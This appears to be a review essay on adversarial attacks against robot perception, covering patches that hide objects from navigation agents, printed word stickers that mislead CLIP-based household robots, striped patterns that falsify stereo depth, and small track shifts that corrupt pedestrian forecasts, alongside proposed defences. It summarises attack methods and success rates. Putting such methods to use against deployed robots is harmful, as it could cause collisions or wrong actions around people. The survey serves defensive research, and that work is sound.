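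The detector missed the patched television in 98% of views, yet the robot still found it in 60% of runs. This could be because the robot had many views of it. If views were independent, a patch that hides the television in 98.35% of them would have a 60% chance of failing at least once in 55 views. A long search takes hundreds of steps, though the television is in view for only some of them.

A change of renderer may also be a reason. The team designed the patch in one renderer and ran the searches in another, the simulator Habitat, which cannot draw transparent materials. The robot therefore saw a different and more conspicuous patch than the one the team had judged natural-looking. The experiment does not establish that one patch can be both inconspicuous and effective against a moving robot. Chen and colleagues did no physical tests, and they leave for later work how noticeable the patch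 is to people.

### From hiding objects to steering the robot

*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) reports that research on such attacks was still limited in 2025, and most of the patch defences it lists were not designed for moving robots. Laboratory attacks have become more ambitious since Chen's experiment. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) targeted agents that follow spoken-style directions through a building, optimising the appearance of a whole object, again with full knowledge of the model. Agents that saw the object stopped early or followed a path the attacker had chosen, even on routes and instructions not used in designing it. *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion* (2025) extended the idea to agents built on vision-language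 models and gave some viewpoints more weight than others in the optimisation.

*AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) tested a black-box attack that made between 49.70% and 87.30% of otherwise successful runs fail, depending on the model. The attack covers the camera's whole view with smooth noise, resembling fog or dust on the lens, rather than using a patch. To find the noise, the attacker has to repeatedly feed altered pictures to the agent and record the probability it gives to each possible move, which nobody standing in a corridor can do. Some of the damage may also not depend on this search, since *NavTrust* (2026) found large performance losses in seven navigation systems under ordinary corruption of their pictures, depth readings and instructions.

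An attacker can control light more easily from inside a building. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) describes a black-box attack on simulated agents that changes the indoor lighting or switches lamps on and off at chosen moments, and reports significant performance losses across tasks and models. A visitor can reach a light switch, but choosing the right moment takes many trials on the agent.

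Physical evidence comes from robot arms. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a black-box patch attack made a real arm fail in every trial, but there were few trials and the assessment was qualitative. The paper also notes that motion smoothing and mechanical slack can partly compensate for the arm's bad decisions. The same may be true of wheeled robots.

### Why a model takes a word for a thing

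All these attacks required finding a pattern or a timing that worked. A single ordinary word can mislead some newer perception models, which match images to phrases and so let a robot look for things no programmer listed in advance.

The best known is CLIP. One part of it turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and another turns a phrase into a list of the same length, v. Its developers trained it on 400 million pictures with text from the web, so that the two lists point in similar directions when picture and text belong together. To decide whether a picture shows a cup, software computes the cosine similarity

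u·v / (|u| |v|)

between the picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a cup", and does the same for other phrases. The highest score wins. Nothing in this calculation separates a picture of a cup from a picture of the word "cup". Text on the web often repeats words visible in the picture beside it, such as the name on a shopfront, so a model that reads them will match more pairs correctly in training.

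Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced where in CLIP this confusion arises. They pasted wrong words onto photographs, then trained simple classifiers on CLIP's internal summary of the image after each layer to measure how much it held about the object and the word. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half, after a few attention heads that concentrate on text. Attention heads are components that gather information from selected parts of the image. By the last layer, the classifiers could recover the wrong word more than 99% of the time. When the team turned these heads away from the text, the wrong words lost much of their influence, which shows that the heads cause the confusion.

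Switching off the heads needs no retraining. It raised accuracy on one set of mislabelled pictures by up to 22.06% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by less than 1%. The resulting model reads text poorly by design, which is a drawback for a robot that also has to follow real signs.

### A false name in a simulated home

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested what such a word does to a robot that can pick things up. Their simulated household robot had to find an object, grasp it, carry it to another piece of furniture and put it down. They placed a sticker with the object's name somewhere along the way. The sticker contained no command and needed no optimisation. An attacker needs only a printer, a few minutes in the home and a guess at what people there will ask the robot to fetch.

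The robot came from a public benchmark called HomeRobot and does not normally use CLIP. Its own detector, DETIC, outlines and labels objects, and Iranmanesh and Liu consider it immune to printed text, so they added CLIP. DETIC still drew the outlines, but CLIP compared each outlined piece of the picture with the name of the goal. If the highest-scoring piece passed 0.28, the robot treated it as the goal, whatever DETIC had called it. They therefore measured a weakness that they had added to the robot, which they justify by pointing to other robots that rely on CLIP. They report fooling one of these, a navigation agent called EmbCLIP, but give no success rate.

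Without stickers, wrong objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the right one between 0.28 and 0.30. The sticker often passed 0.28. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that no threshold could admit the real object and exclude the sticker, because CLIP compares both with the same phrase. That does not quite follow, since two different pictures could score differently against the same phrase.

Without interference, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 test tasks. In 860 it never found the object, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. The researchers kept the 10 successes and these 49 failures, because a wrong pick in those 59 tasks could be attributed to the sticker. In each, they placed the sticker nearer to the starting point than the real object, at a visible height and facing the robot's expected approach.

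The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks, an attack success rate of 67.8%. It did so in 7 of the 10 tasks it had originally completed and 33 of the other 49. In the 19 tasks where the attack failed, the viewing angle or an obstruction kept the sticker's score too low, and the robot behaved as if the sticker were not there. The rate therefore applies to easy searches with a well-placed sticker.

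In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. The simulator does not model contact and attaches an object to the gripper once the gripper is close enough. A real gripper might not be able to lift a sticker off a table, so the experiment is better evidence that the robot would choose the wrong target than that it would deliver it.

The remaining three cases are more worrying. In each, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, and DETIC's outline of the knife included some of the sticker's text. CLIP responded to that text, and the robot picked up the knife.

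### How the map keeps the error

The robot's map divides the home into 5 cm cubes. When the robot labels an object, the software combines the object's outline with the depth readings to work out which cubes the object occupies, then writes the label into them. The planner reads these labels each time it chooses the next step and never checks them against a new picture, so the sticker has to pass the threshold only once.

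In several runs, the robot saw the sticker, kept exploring for some seconds, then used the map to return and collect it. Iranmanesh and Liu compare this to cache poisoning, in which an attacker plants one false entry in a computer's stored data and every later lookup returns it. However, they left the sticker in place, and it was in view again when the robot grasped it. The runs show that the robot acted on stored labels without checking them, but not that a check would have produced a different label.

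Chen's patch hides real objects rather than adding false ones to the robot's map, so if the detector misses a television, a later, clearer view can fill the gap. The patch takes far more preparation than the sticker, since its designer needs the detector's parameters and a three-dimensional model of the scene, but it works on an ordinary detector that cannot read text. The patch reduced the robot's completed searches by roughly 24%, and the sticker diverted 67.8% of the tasks in its pool. These figures come from different robots doing different jobs, so they are not a direct comparison of patterns and words.

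The effects of a brief error can also outlast its cause when the robot keeps no map, because the robot's own movements change the scene. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. They added a patch digitally to the arm's camera pictures, waited until it began to affect the arm's movements, and removed it after different delays. When they removed the patch after about two seconds, the arm still completed its task in 36.2% of runs. When they instead pushed the arm off course by the same amounts in random directions, it recovered in 89.9% of runs, or 87.0% when they kept to one random direction throughout. The optimised patch had therefore led the arm into situations that were unusually hard to recover from, so removing the patch no longer helped much.

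A wheeled robot in a corridor can usually turn round, so its wrong moves should be easier to undo than those of an arm that has knocked something over. A wrong turn would mostly waste time, unless it took the robot down a step or into a lift.

### What a second look can correct

Moving to get a better view is one proposed defence against patches. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) trains an agent to choose where to look next to gather evidence hidden or distorted by a patch, and *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) extends the method. This defence suits a slow indoor robot, which has time for a detour of a few steps. How much it helps depends on whether the errors differ from view to view.

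Iranmanesh and Liu suggest that the robot confirm a label from several angles before writing it into the map. Suppose a detector mistakes an object for a cup in 2% of views, by chance. If three views have to agree and the errors are independent, the risk falls to 0.02³, or 8 in a million. A sticker that misleads CLIP in 90% of views passes the same test with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. The rule therefore removes nearly all chance errors but does little against a legible sticker. It might have prevented the mistake with the knives, because from another angle the text would probably have fallen outside the outline.

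The rule makes a robot harder to fool with false objects, but it also makes real objects easier to hide from it. Suppose a patch hides a television in 95% of views and the robot gets 20 independent looks. If one detection is enough, the robot has a 64% chance of finding the television. If it needs three, the chance drops to about 8%. The designer therefore has to decide which mistake is worse. A robot fetching medicine may do better to come back empty-handed than with the wrong box, but for a robot looking for people on the floor, missing someone is certainly worse than a false alarm.

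*SafeVantage* (Lewis, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that records which positions support each claim about an object. The system answers "yes" only if its estimated probability is high enough and two sightings from different positions place the object at nearly the same spot, and it can decline to answer. In 232 simulated homes, with eight moves allowed, it answered 58% of questions about whether an object was present, while the comparison method answered 38%. It also had a lower total penalty for errors. However, the tests did not include an attacker. A sticker on a table that the robot mistakes for a cup is a real object in a fixed place, so sightings from two sides would place the false cup at the same spot.

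Failing to see something is also evidence, and a patch can exploit that. To choose its next viewpoint, SafeVantage estimates what a further look would tell it. If p is the current belief that the object is there, o the chance of detecting it from the new viewpoint and φ the chance of a false detection, then after a look that finds nothing the belief becomes

p(1 − o) / (1 − po − (1 − p)φ).

With p = 0.5, o = 0.9 and φ = 0.02, one empty look lowers the belief to 9%, and a second lowers it to 1%. These updates are sound when misses are accidental. But if a patch causes both misses, the robot becomes almost certain that the room has no television even though one is in view. It may then mark the room as searched and not return, which makes the error last.

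Iranmanesh and Liu propose two further remedies but tested neither. The robot could run CLIP again on a fresh picture just before grasping. This would catch an outdated label, but the sticker is even easier to read up close. Alternatively, software could look for printed text in the picture and treat CLIP's label as suspect wherever it finds some. This addresses the cause, but many household objects have their names printed on them, and a robot that treats every printed box as suspect will often ask for help. Depth readings might settle some of these cases, because a flat sticker lacks the shape of a real cup.

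Buildings open to the public have words on many doors, posters and cupboards, so a robot that finds things with a model like CLIP could make this mistake even if nobody is trying to deceive it. A delivery robot that drives to fixed points on a stored map is much less vulnerable to such labels, because it does not look for its destination by name.

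## Striped patterns that falsify a robot's sense of distance

Even a robot that ignores labels needs to know how far away the nearest obstacle is. Many robots work this out from a pair of cameras. The method depends on finding the same point in both pictures, but a regular pattern, such as the slats of a fence, contains many points that look the same.

### Distance from two cameras

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces stereo vision with a finger held upright in front of the face. If you close one eye and then the other, the finger seems to jump sideways. The size of the jump is called the disparity, and it is larger for nearer objects.

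Let f be a camera's focal length in pixels. An object w metres wide at a distance of Z metres then covers fw/Z pixels of the picture. If the second camera sits B metres to the side of the first, a stationary object shifts between the two pictures as if it had moved B metres. The shift is therefore d = fB/Z pixels, which gives the distance:

Z = fB/d.

Suppose f is 700 pixels and the cameras are 0.12 m apart, so fB is 84. An obstacle 3 m away has a shift of 28 pixels. If the software measures 27 instead, the obstacle appears at 3.1 m, which hardly matters. At 10 m the shift is 8.4 pixels, and the same one-pixel error puts the obstacle at 11.4 m. *Training Deep Stereo Matching Networks on Tree Branch Imagery* (2026), a study of stereo vision for a small pruning drone, also warns that small pixel errors matter more at longer distances.

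### One stripe off

The software first aligns the two pictures so that each point lies on the same row in both. It then takes a small window of the left picture, compares it with windows along the same row of the right picture, and picks the most similar. A stained brick matches only one window, but with a fence of upright slats, the window one slat along fits almost as well as the correct one, and slight camera noise may determine which one the software picks.

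If the slats are 8 pixels apart in the picture, the software may find a shift of 20 or 36 pixels instead of 28. The fence then appears to be 4.2 m or 2.3 m away.

This error does not fade as the robot approaches. Slats that are s metres apart are fs/Z pixels apart in the picture, so a slip of one slat changes the shift from fB/Z to f(B − s)/Z or f(B + s)/Z. For a flat surface facing the cameras, the apparent distance becomes

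Z × B/(B − s) or Z × B/(B + s).

In the example, s is about 3.4 cm, and at any distance the fence appears either 40% too far away or 22% too close. The formula also shows that a wider gap between the cameras reduces the error. With cameras 0.3 m apart, the same fence would appear only 13% too far away or 10% too close. Small robots have less room for a wide gap than cars do, so an ordinary fence can mislead them more.

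To see how this affects a planner, suppose a robot is moving at 1.8 m/s (about 4 mph) and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 0.8 m to stop, and its planner starts braking when an obstacle appears to be 1 m away.

| Match | Apparent distance of an obstacle at 3 m | True distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0 m | 1.0 m | Stops 0.2 m short |
| One stripe off, too far | 4.2 m | 0.71 m | Hits the obstacle at 0.6 m/s |
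| Three stripes off, too far | 21 m | 0.14 m | Hits the obstacle at 1.6 m/s |
| One stripe off, too close | 2.3 m | 1.29 m | Stops 0.5 m short |

A slip of one stripe causes a bump at walking pace, but a slip of three leaves the robot almost no time to brake. The table assumes that the slip stays the same throughout the approach. If the size of the slip kept changing, the obstacle would appear to jump back and forth by a metre or more, and a tracker could reject that motion as impossible.

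An obstacle that appears closer than it is also appears nearer to the robot's path, so this error can cause trouble even though it looks harmless in the table. The software places every object along the camera's line of sight to it, so shortening the distance by 22% also shortens the sideways offset by 22%. A slatted bench whose nearest edge is 0.6 m to the side of the robot's course would appear to be 0.47 m to the side. If the planner requires 0.5 m of clearance, the robot will swerve or stop even though it has enough room to pass.

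### The Florida experiments

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida press release from September, announced tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's group and two universities in Japan. They tested several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and learned models, and all were vulnerable. A small, well-placed pattern was enough to make an obstacle appear closer or farther away than it was.

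In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system misjudged part of it as close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. It is not clear from this description whether the vehicle braked. A photograph published with the release shows researchers holding a large white panel against the back of a car. If they projected onto that panel, the pattern would have been clearer than on dark paint.

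The release names no algorithms, models or vehicles and gives no distance errors, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the worked example above. The full study is scheduled for a computer security conference in November 2026. The release says the vulnerability could affect delivery robots and drones but reports no tests on either. The geometry supports the claim, because the formula is the same for any pair of cameras.

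Rampazzi stresses that the problem needs no attacker, since stripes on a fence can cause it. A robot in a public building passes railings, radiators, blinds and tiled walls every day. Stripes differ in this way from the stickers and patches of earlier experiments, which somebody had to design. Operators therefore have a reason to fix the problem even if no one ever attacks their robots.

The group developed two defences. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to recognise a repeating pattern and avoid choosing a wrong distance. They altered the learned models themselves to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi contrasts this with adding more troublesome patterns to the training data, which would leave the cause in place. The release gives no success rates for either defence.

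A common way to recognise an ambiguous match is to compare the best-fitting window with the runner-up and reject both if they fit almost equally well. This leaves a gap in the robot's distance map. If the planner treats the gap as empty space, the robot may drive into the fence, and if it treats the gap as an obstacle, the robot will stop for every railing. The software needs another source of distance measurements to fill the gap.

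### How earlier attacks falsified distance

A single camera has no shift between two images to measure, so a learned model has to estimate distance from cues such as size and perspective. The first physical attacks on such models used flat patches, which lost much of their effect when the angle or distance changed. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) addressed this by covering a whole vehicle in an optimised texture. These attacks exploit what a particular model has learned about appearances, whereas stripes exploit the matching step that every two-camera method needs. This would explain why the Florida group found the weakness in such different systems.

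Attacks on camera pairs go back at least to *DoubleStar* (2021), which used beams of light. Bright lights cause glare in both cameras, and the software can match the glare from one light with that from another. In one arrangement, with the projectors 9 m away, this produced a false obstacle close to the cameras. In another, it made a real obstacle appear far away.

Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *DepthVanish* that repeated textures had misled stereo models when inserted digitally, but did poorly when printed as physical patches. The team optimised the striped layout together with the texture, and the resulting patches misled two learned models, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, as well as a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera in real conditions.

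The need for optimisation seems to conflict with the Florida group's claim that a simple pattern is enough. This may be because the two groups had different aims. Xing and colleagues wanted a nearby surface to vanish from the distance picture, while the Florida group only needed part of a vehicle to appear closer in its driving test. Plain stripes may therefore be enough to cause a needless stop, while causing a collision may take more preparation.

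*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of a collision, from a closed-loop simulation in which a self-driving car came up behind a vehicle covered in an adversarial texture. Without the texture, the car slowed down and began to change lanes, but with it the car kept its speed and lane and ran into the vehicle. The paper also tested a texture on a model of a person, which then blended into the background in the depth map.

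That last result is the most worrying for a robot among people, but it also comes from a simulator, and the texture covered the person. An ordinary striped shirt should cause much less trouble, because the software can correctly match plenty of points on the wearer's face, legs and outline.

### Whether another sensor would expose the error

Stripes barely affect lidar. In the worked example, lidar would measure 3 m to the fence, while the cameras would measure 4.2 m. A one-pixel error accounts for only about 0.1 m at that distance, so a 1.2 m gap is a strong sign that something is wrong.

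Detecting a disagreement between stereo cameras and lidar does not show which sensor is right. Duke University's *WARNING*, an article about attacks on lidar, proposes using stereo cameras to check lidar rather than the reverse. Spencer Hallyburton, who led the Duke study, says in the article that no software has been sufficiently validated for judging whether the two agree, or for deciding what to do if they do not.

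A cautious designer could make the robot act on whichever distance is shorter. This would prevent late braking, because the lidar still measures 3 m to the fence. But the robot would still stop needlessly when stripes make the fence appear too close, because the false distance is then the shorter one. Trusting lidar alone would avoid both errors with the fence but cause others indoors. Xataka's *Los robots no siempre saben que una pared de cristal existe* explains that part of a laser pulse can pass through a glass partition and reflect off whatever stands behind it, while another part may bounce away and never return. Cameras also struggle with glass because it has almost no texture. Both sensors can therefore miss the same partition, so their agreement is weak evidence that the path is clear.

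An attacker can also target the lidar. The University of Florida (2022) reported that precisely timed lasers could create a blind spot in front of a vehicle large enough to hide a pedestrian. Keio University's *Discovery of a Method to Disable Autonomous Driving Sensors* (2025) describes an attack that works from a long distance on a moving vehicle. The Keio Computing and Sensing Group says that its defence software, PULSAR-Net, restored 92% of the vehicle laser points erased by an attack when the lidar was stationary, and 73% when it was moving. Lidar is still a useful check against stripes, because an attacker would have to aim a timed laser at the sensor as well as put up a pattern, which is much harder than putting up a pattern alone.

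Thermal cameras are a weaker check. Rampazzi's group found that surrounding heat sources can make them miss real obstacles or detect false ones, according to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026).

Ultrasound is probably the best value for a slow robot. Paint does not affect the echo, and glass reflects it. Cheap ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres and give a poor sense of direction, but the robot in the table needs only 0.8 m to stop. With the same brakes, a robot at 11 mph, the top speed of Serve's third generation, would need about 6 m, and an ultrasonic sensor might detect the obstacle too late. These are inferences from physics, not results of tests with striped obstacles.

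### What a second pair of cameras adds

An identical second pair of cameras would probably make the same mistake as the first, but a pair with a different gap would not. If the second pair's cameras are 0.15 m apart, a mismatch of one stripe puts the fence at 3.9 m or 2.4 m, compared with 4.2 m or 2.3 m for the first pair. Only the true distance of 3 m fits both. The software has to keep all the plausible matches from each pair and look for the distance they share, because if it keeps only the best match from each, both may be wrong.

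A pair of cameras mounted one above the other would also help against vertical stripes, which do not repeat from top to bottom. The pair would often find no clear match on them, which is safer than a false match if the planner handles missing distances properly. A checkerboard repeats in both directions, so the pattern in the Florida driving test might mislead this pair too.

A pair of cameras needs both pictures to calculate distance, so a clean picture from one camera cannot correct for a distorted picture from the other. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers placed a scratched glass cover over one camera of an Intel RealSense and left the other clean, and the distance error still occurred.

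Another approach is to give the matching software a few reliable distances. Some depth cameras project dots onto the scene to give blank or repetitive surfaces distinctive points, but the dots fade in sunlight and over distance. In *Active Stereo in the Wild through Virtual Pattern Projection*, Bartolomei, Poggi and colleagues (2024) replace the projector with a sensor that measures the distance to a small number of points. Their software draws matching marks at those points in both camera images. On a striped fence, such marks would make one match stand out from its neighbours. The team designed the method to improve stereo vision in general, and its value against a deliberate pattern depends on whether the sensor's points land on that pattern.

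### Robots that rely on cameras alone

The pavement robots with published sensor lists, such as Starship's, have other sensors to check their cameras against. The companies have not published how their software resolves disagreements between sensors, so the other sensors would not necessarily correct a false distance.

Cheaper robots are more exposed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that cameras are attractive for their cost and size, and a builder who saves money by leaving out lidar may leave out every other distance sensor too. Research robots that navigate with one colour camera avoid the stripe problem because they don't match anything between two pictures, but they are open to older attacks on single-camera distance estimates. WayTrace uses depth images to avoid obstacles, so how well it would cope with a striped obstacle depends on how the robot obtains those images.

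*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes tests of two adversarial patches on a ground vehicle. The researchers drove the vehicle towards the patches, stopped 2 m away and collected about 144 pairs of pictures in each test. The vehicle had no lidar to measure the true distance, so they estimated that from pictures as well, using unique colours that the software could match reliably. A robot working in a corridor could not check its distance this way because it cannot recolour the objects around it.

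## From a misplaced pedestrian to a wrong path

A robot has to plan around where people will be in a few seconds, so a small jump in a person's measured position can put the forecast metres off, as with the woman and the pushchair. If the robot misjudges its distance from a fixed object such as a fence, it can recover with the next good measurement.

### Forecasts and how a planner uses them

A trajectory predictor takes a track, which is a list of a person's recent positions on the ground, and outputs a list of future positions. The pedestrian predictors described below use 8 or 9 past positions to forecast the next 12.

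Researchers score a forecast against the path the person really took. If ŷₜ is the forecast position at step t, yₜ the true one and T the number of steps, then

- the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖ over all T steps, and
- the final displacement error (FDE) is ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖ at the last step, t = T.

A forecast that drifts another 10 cm off course at each of 12 steps has an ADE of 65 cm and an FDE of 1.2 m. Neither measure records the error's direction, which matters a great deal for a robot.

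The planner then checks each candidate path against the forecasts. If rₜ is the robot's position at step t, the planner typically accepts a path only if ‖rₜ − ŷₜ‖ is at least some safety distance for every person at every step. Suppose the safety distance is 0.5 m and a path would pass 1 m from a woman. If her track shows a false sideways speed of 0.3 m/s towards the path, the forecast for two seconds ahead puts her 0.4 m from the robot, and the planner rejects a safe path. If the false speed points the other way, a path that would pass 0.2 m from her appears to leave 0.8 m, and the planner accepts it.

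Planners repeat this check many times, so a better forecast soon replaces a single bad one, and an error has to persist to do much harm. The robot in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026), for example, updates its decision ten times a second.

### Shifts of a few centimetres

Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, tested six neural predictors on recorded tracks of real pedestrians. They searched for small shifts in one person's past positions that would make the predictor forecast a collision, meaning that she would come within 20 cm of somebody else. People rarely walk into one another, so the team treated such a forecast as a sign that the predictor had not properly learned how people behave. They let each position shift by up to 20 cm because even the best methods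 for locating people had a larger average error.

| Predictor | Forecast collisions, original tracks | Forecast collisions, altered tracks | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| Directional-Pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

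The last two predictors used differently prepared data, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of the others. Random shifts were much less harmful. With shifts averaging about 20 cm, Directional-Pooling forecast collisions in 17.6% of cases, still more than double its normal rate, so ordinary measurement error is a problem too.

The predictors depended too heavily on the last observed position, and the attack tended to make its largest changes there. A simple predictor shows why this is effective. If it assumes that a person will keep repeating her last step, moving her last observed position sideways by δ shifts the position predicted k steps ahead by (k + 1)δ. A shift of 3 cm therefore becomes 39 cm at the twelfth step.

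Shifts designed for one predictor also worked on others, causing collisions in their forecasts in 40.8% to 88.4% of cases. They had almost no effect on an older hand-written model, whose collision rate rose from zero to at most 1.3%. That model's formula makes people repel one another like charged particles, so it avoids collisions by design, though its forecasts are less accurate.

This attack alters the tracks inside a robot's software rather than the camera images. Someone with that access could probably edit the motor commands as well, so the experiment is not a realistic threat by itself. The forecast collisions were between two pedestrians, and no robot took part. The experiment is more useful as a measure of how small a tracking error can spoil a forecast. To exploit this, a passer-by would have to shift the track using something in front of the camera.

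### How a few wrong frames capture a track

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, showed how errors in images can move a track in the kind of tracker that self-driving cars commonly use. The tracker stores a position and a velocity for each object. It predicts where the object will be in the next frame, finds the detected box that best overlaps this prediction, and moves its estimate part of the way towards that box. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which weighs the prediction against the new measurement.

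With settings recommended for 30 frames per second, the tracker also keeps a track for 60 frames after the detector loses the object, and starts a new track only after the detector finds an object in 6 frames. An attack that only hides an object must therefore work in 60 consecutive frames to remove the track. Even an attack that works in 98% of frames has only about a 30% chance of doing this, assuming that the frames are independent.

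Jia's team used an adversarial patch that erased the detector's real box around an object and produced a similar one a little to the side. The tracker matched the false box to the object because it was close to the object's predicted position, and then estimated that the object had started moving sideways.

A simplified tracker illustrates how quickly this can happen. It moves its estimate 60% of the way to each new box and adds 20% of the apparent change in speed to its velocity estimate. It is following a standing person whose box is 0.5 m wide. In each attacked frame, the false box appears 10 cm to the side of the tracker's prediction.

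| Attacked frames | Track's distance from the person | False sideways speed | Overlap between the next prediction and the real box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 cm | 0.6 m/s | 0.72 |
| 2 | 14 cm | 1.2 m/s | 0.47 |
| 3 | 24 cm | 1.8 m/s | 0.25 |

The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the tracker requires an overlap of at least 0.3 for a match, it recovers after one or two bad frames, because the real box still matches and corrects the track. After three bad frames, the real box no longer matches. The track then continues uncorrected at 1.8 m/s, and after two seconds it is almost 4 m from the person.

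Tracking averages out errors only if they point in different directions and the correct measurements still reach the right track. The attack violates both conditions. The tracker's tolerance for gaps, which normally protects the robot from missed detections, then preserves the false track.

In Jia and colleagues' own tests, the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three, it succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. The team tested digital patches on 20 driving videos, picked by hand from 100.

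Once the patch stops working, the real person is missing from the tracks for about 0.2 seconds, until the tracker starts a new track for them. In that time, a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 m and a robot at 4 mph travels 0.36 m. But a false track crossing the robot's path can last two seconds, which is long enough to make the robot stop or swerve. So for a slow robot, the attack seems more likely to cause a needless manoeuvre than a collision, unless the patch keeps working as the robot approaches.

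### Confusing a tracker on foot

Later researchers doubted that Jia's patch would work on a real street. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, point out that the patch has to erase one box and create another at the same time, and that Jia's team did not test more advanced trackers, some of which also compare people's appearance. In their own attack, which uses no patch, the attacker walks close to another person and abruptly changes pace. The tracker's predictions then fit the wrong people, and the tracker gives the attacker's identity to the other person.

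In simulation, an attacker following a precisely calculated path fooled a basic tracker called SORT every time, and the same paths fooled five newer trackers up to 93% of the time. Real people, using simple manoeuvres and without seeing the tracker's output, succeeded in up to 45% of attempts. The team ran the trackers on recorded video of these attempts, so no vehicle or robot responded.

The images in this attack are genuine and the detector processes them correctly, so hardening the detector would not help. A tracker might also sometimes confuse people in a crowd without an attack, because people change pace for ordinary reasons. Swapping two people's identities matters most when they then go different ways, because each forecast starts from the other person's history. A robot guiding a visitor through a hospital could end up waiting for the wrong person.

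### A parked car that seems to pull out

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of how a pattern can lead to a driving decision. It presents a fixed pattern for a car's bodywork that pushes the car's detected position further sideways as the viewer moves, so the car appears to be pulling into the viewer's path. Most physical attacks try to keep a pattern effective despite changes in viewing angle, but this one relies on those changes.

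Over three frames, the detected position was off by 12, 29 and then 52 cm on average. The tracker and predictor treated this as real motion, which shifted the forecasts by about 3 m. The planner braked hard in 55.3% of cases with one set of tracking and planning software and in 62.2% with another. The highest rate, 87.5%, comes from only eight scenes, which the team used both to design the pattern and to test it.

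The team rendered the pattern onto recorded driving footage, so the braking could not change what the cameras captured next. The attack also needs detailed knowledge of the detector. When the researchers tried a pattern on a detector it was not designed for, the final shift was at most 13 cm.

When the team tailored the pattern to particular scenes, it worked better at close range, at low relative speed and when the viewing angle changed a lot. A delivery robot passing a parked van would be slow and close, but its view would change less from one frame to the next, which might weaken the effect. A pattern on a person's clothes would be harder to control because fabric folds and swings.

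Ju and colleagues also describe earlier work by Lou and colleagues, who placed objects near parked vehicles to mislead lidar and found that the errors carried through to tracking and prediction.

### Training predictors on attacked tracks

Saadatnejad's team used their attack to retrain the Directional-Pooling predictor on both original and altered tracks. For this test, they limited each shift to 3 cm instead of 20 cm, so the rates are not comparable with the 88% above.

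| Version | ADE / FDE | Forecast collisions, original tracks | Forecast collisions, altered tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 / 1.23 m | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Retrained with random noise | 0.57 / 1.23 m | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| Retrained with attacked tracks | 0.60 / 1.28 m | 6.5% | 14.7% |

Adversarial training more than halved the collisions under attack with a small loss of accuracy, while random noise barely helped. Smoothing the tracks before prediction, a less demanding defence, lowered the collision rate from 88.0% to 61.6% with the 20 cm limit, but the rate rose to 72.0% when attackers accounted for the smoothing.

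*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuller training method for cars. Many predictors draw random numbers to generate several possible futures, which makes it hard to find the most harmful shifts to train on. The method therefore fixes the random part at its most likely value while searching for those shifts.

They also found that a model trained on heavily disturbed inputs may learn to ignore its inputs. To prevent this, they trained on unaltered tracks at the same time and penalised the model when its internal summary of a track changed too much under attack. They also added artificial but drivable car tracks to limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary tracks.

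They tested the method on the predictor AgentFormer, counting only the best of five forecasts each time. An attack with shifts of up to 1 m raised AgentFormer's average displacement error from 1.86 to 8.57 m. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the error under attack to 6.81 m but raised the error on unaltered tracks to 2.56 m. With the new method, the error was 2.86 m under attack and 1.95 m on unaltered tracks.

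The new training helped less against an older attack that had to produce more natural movements. That attack raised the original predictor's error to only 3.34 m, and the training reduced it to 2.21 m. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) raises the related objection that an altered track may amount to a different manoeuvre, in which case the changed forecast may be right.

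Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner. The original version led to ten collisions under attack, and the retrained version avoided all of them. This is encouraging, but with only ten cases, the true collision rate could still be about one in four. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react.

The method would need changes before it suited pedestrians. A shift of 1 m keeps a car in its lane but could put a person on the other side of a narrow pavement. The artificial tracks come from a model of how cars steer, but people can stop dead or step sideways.

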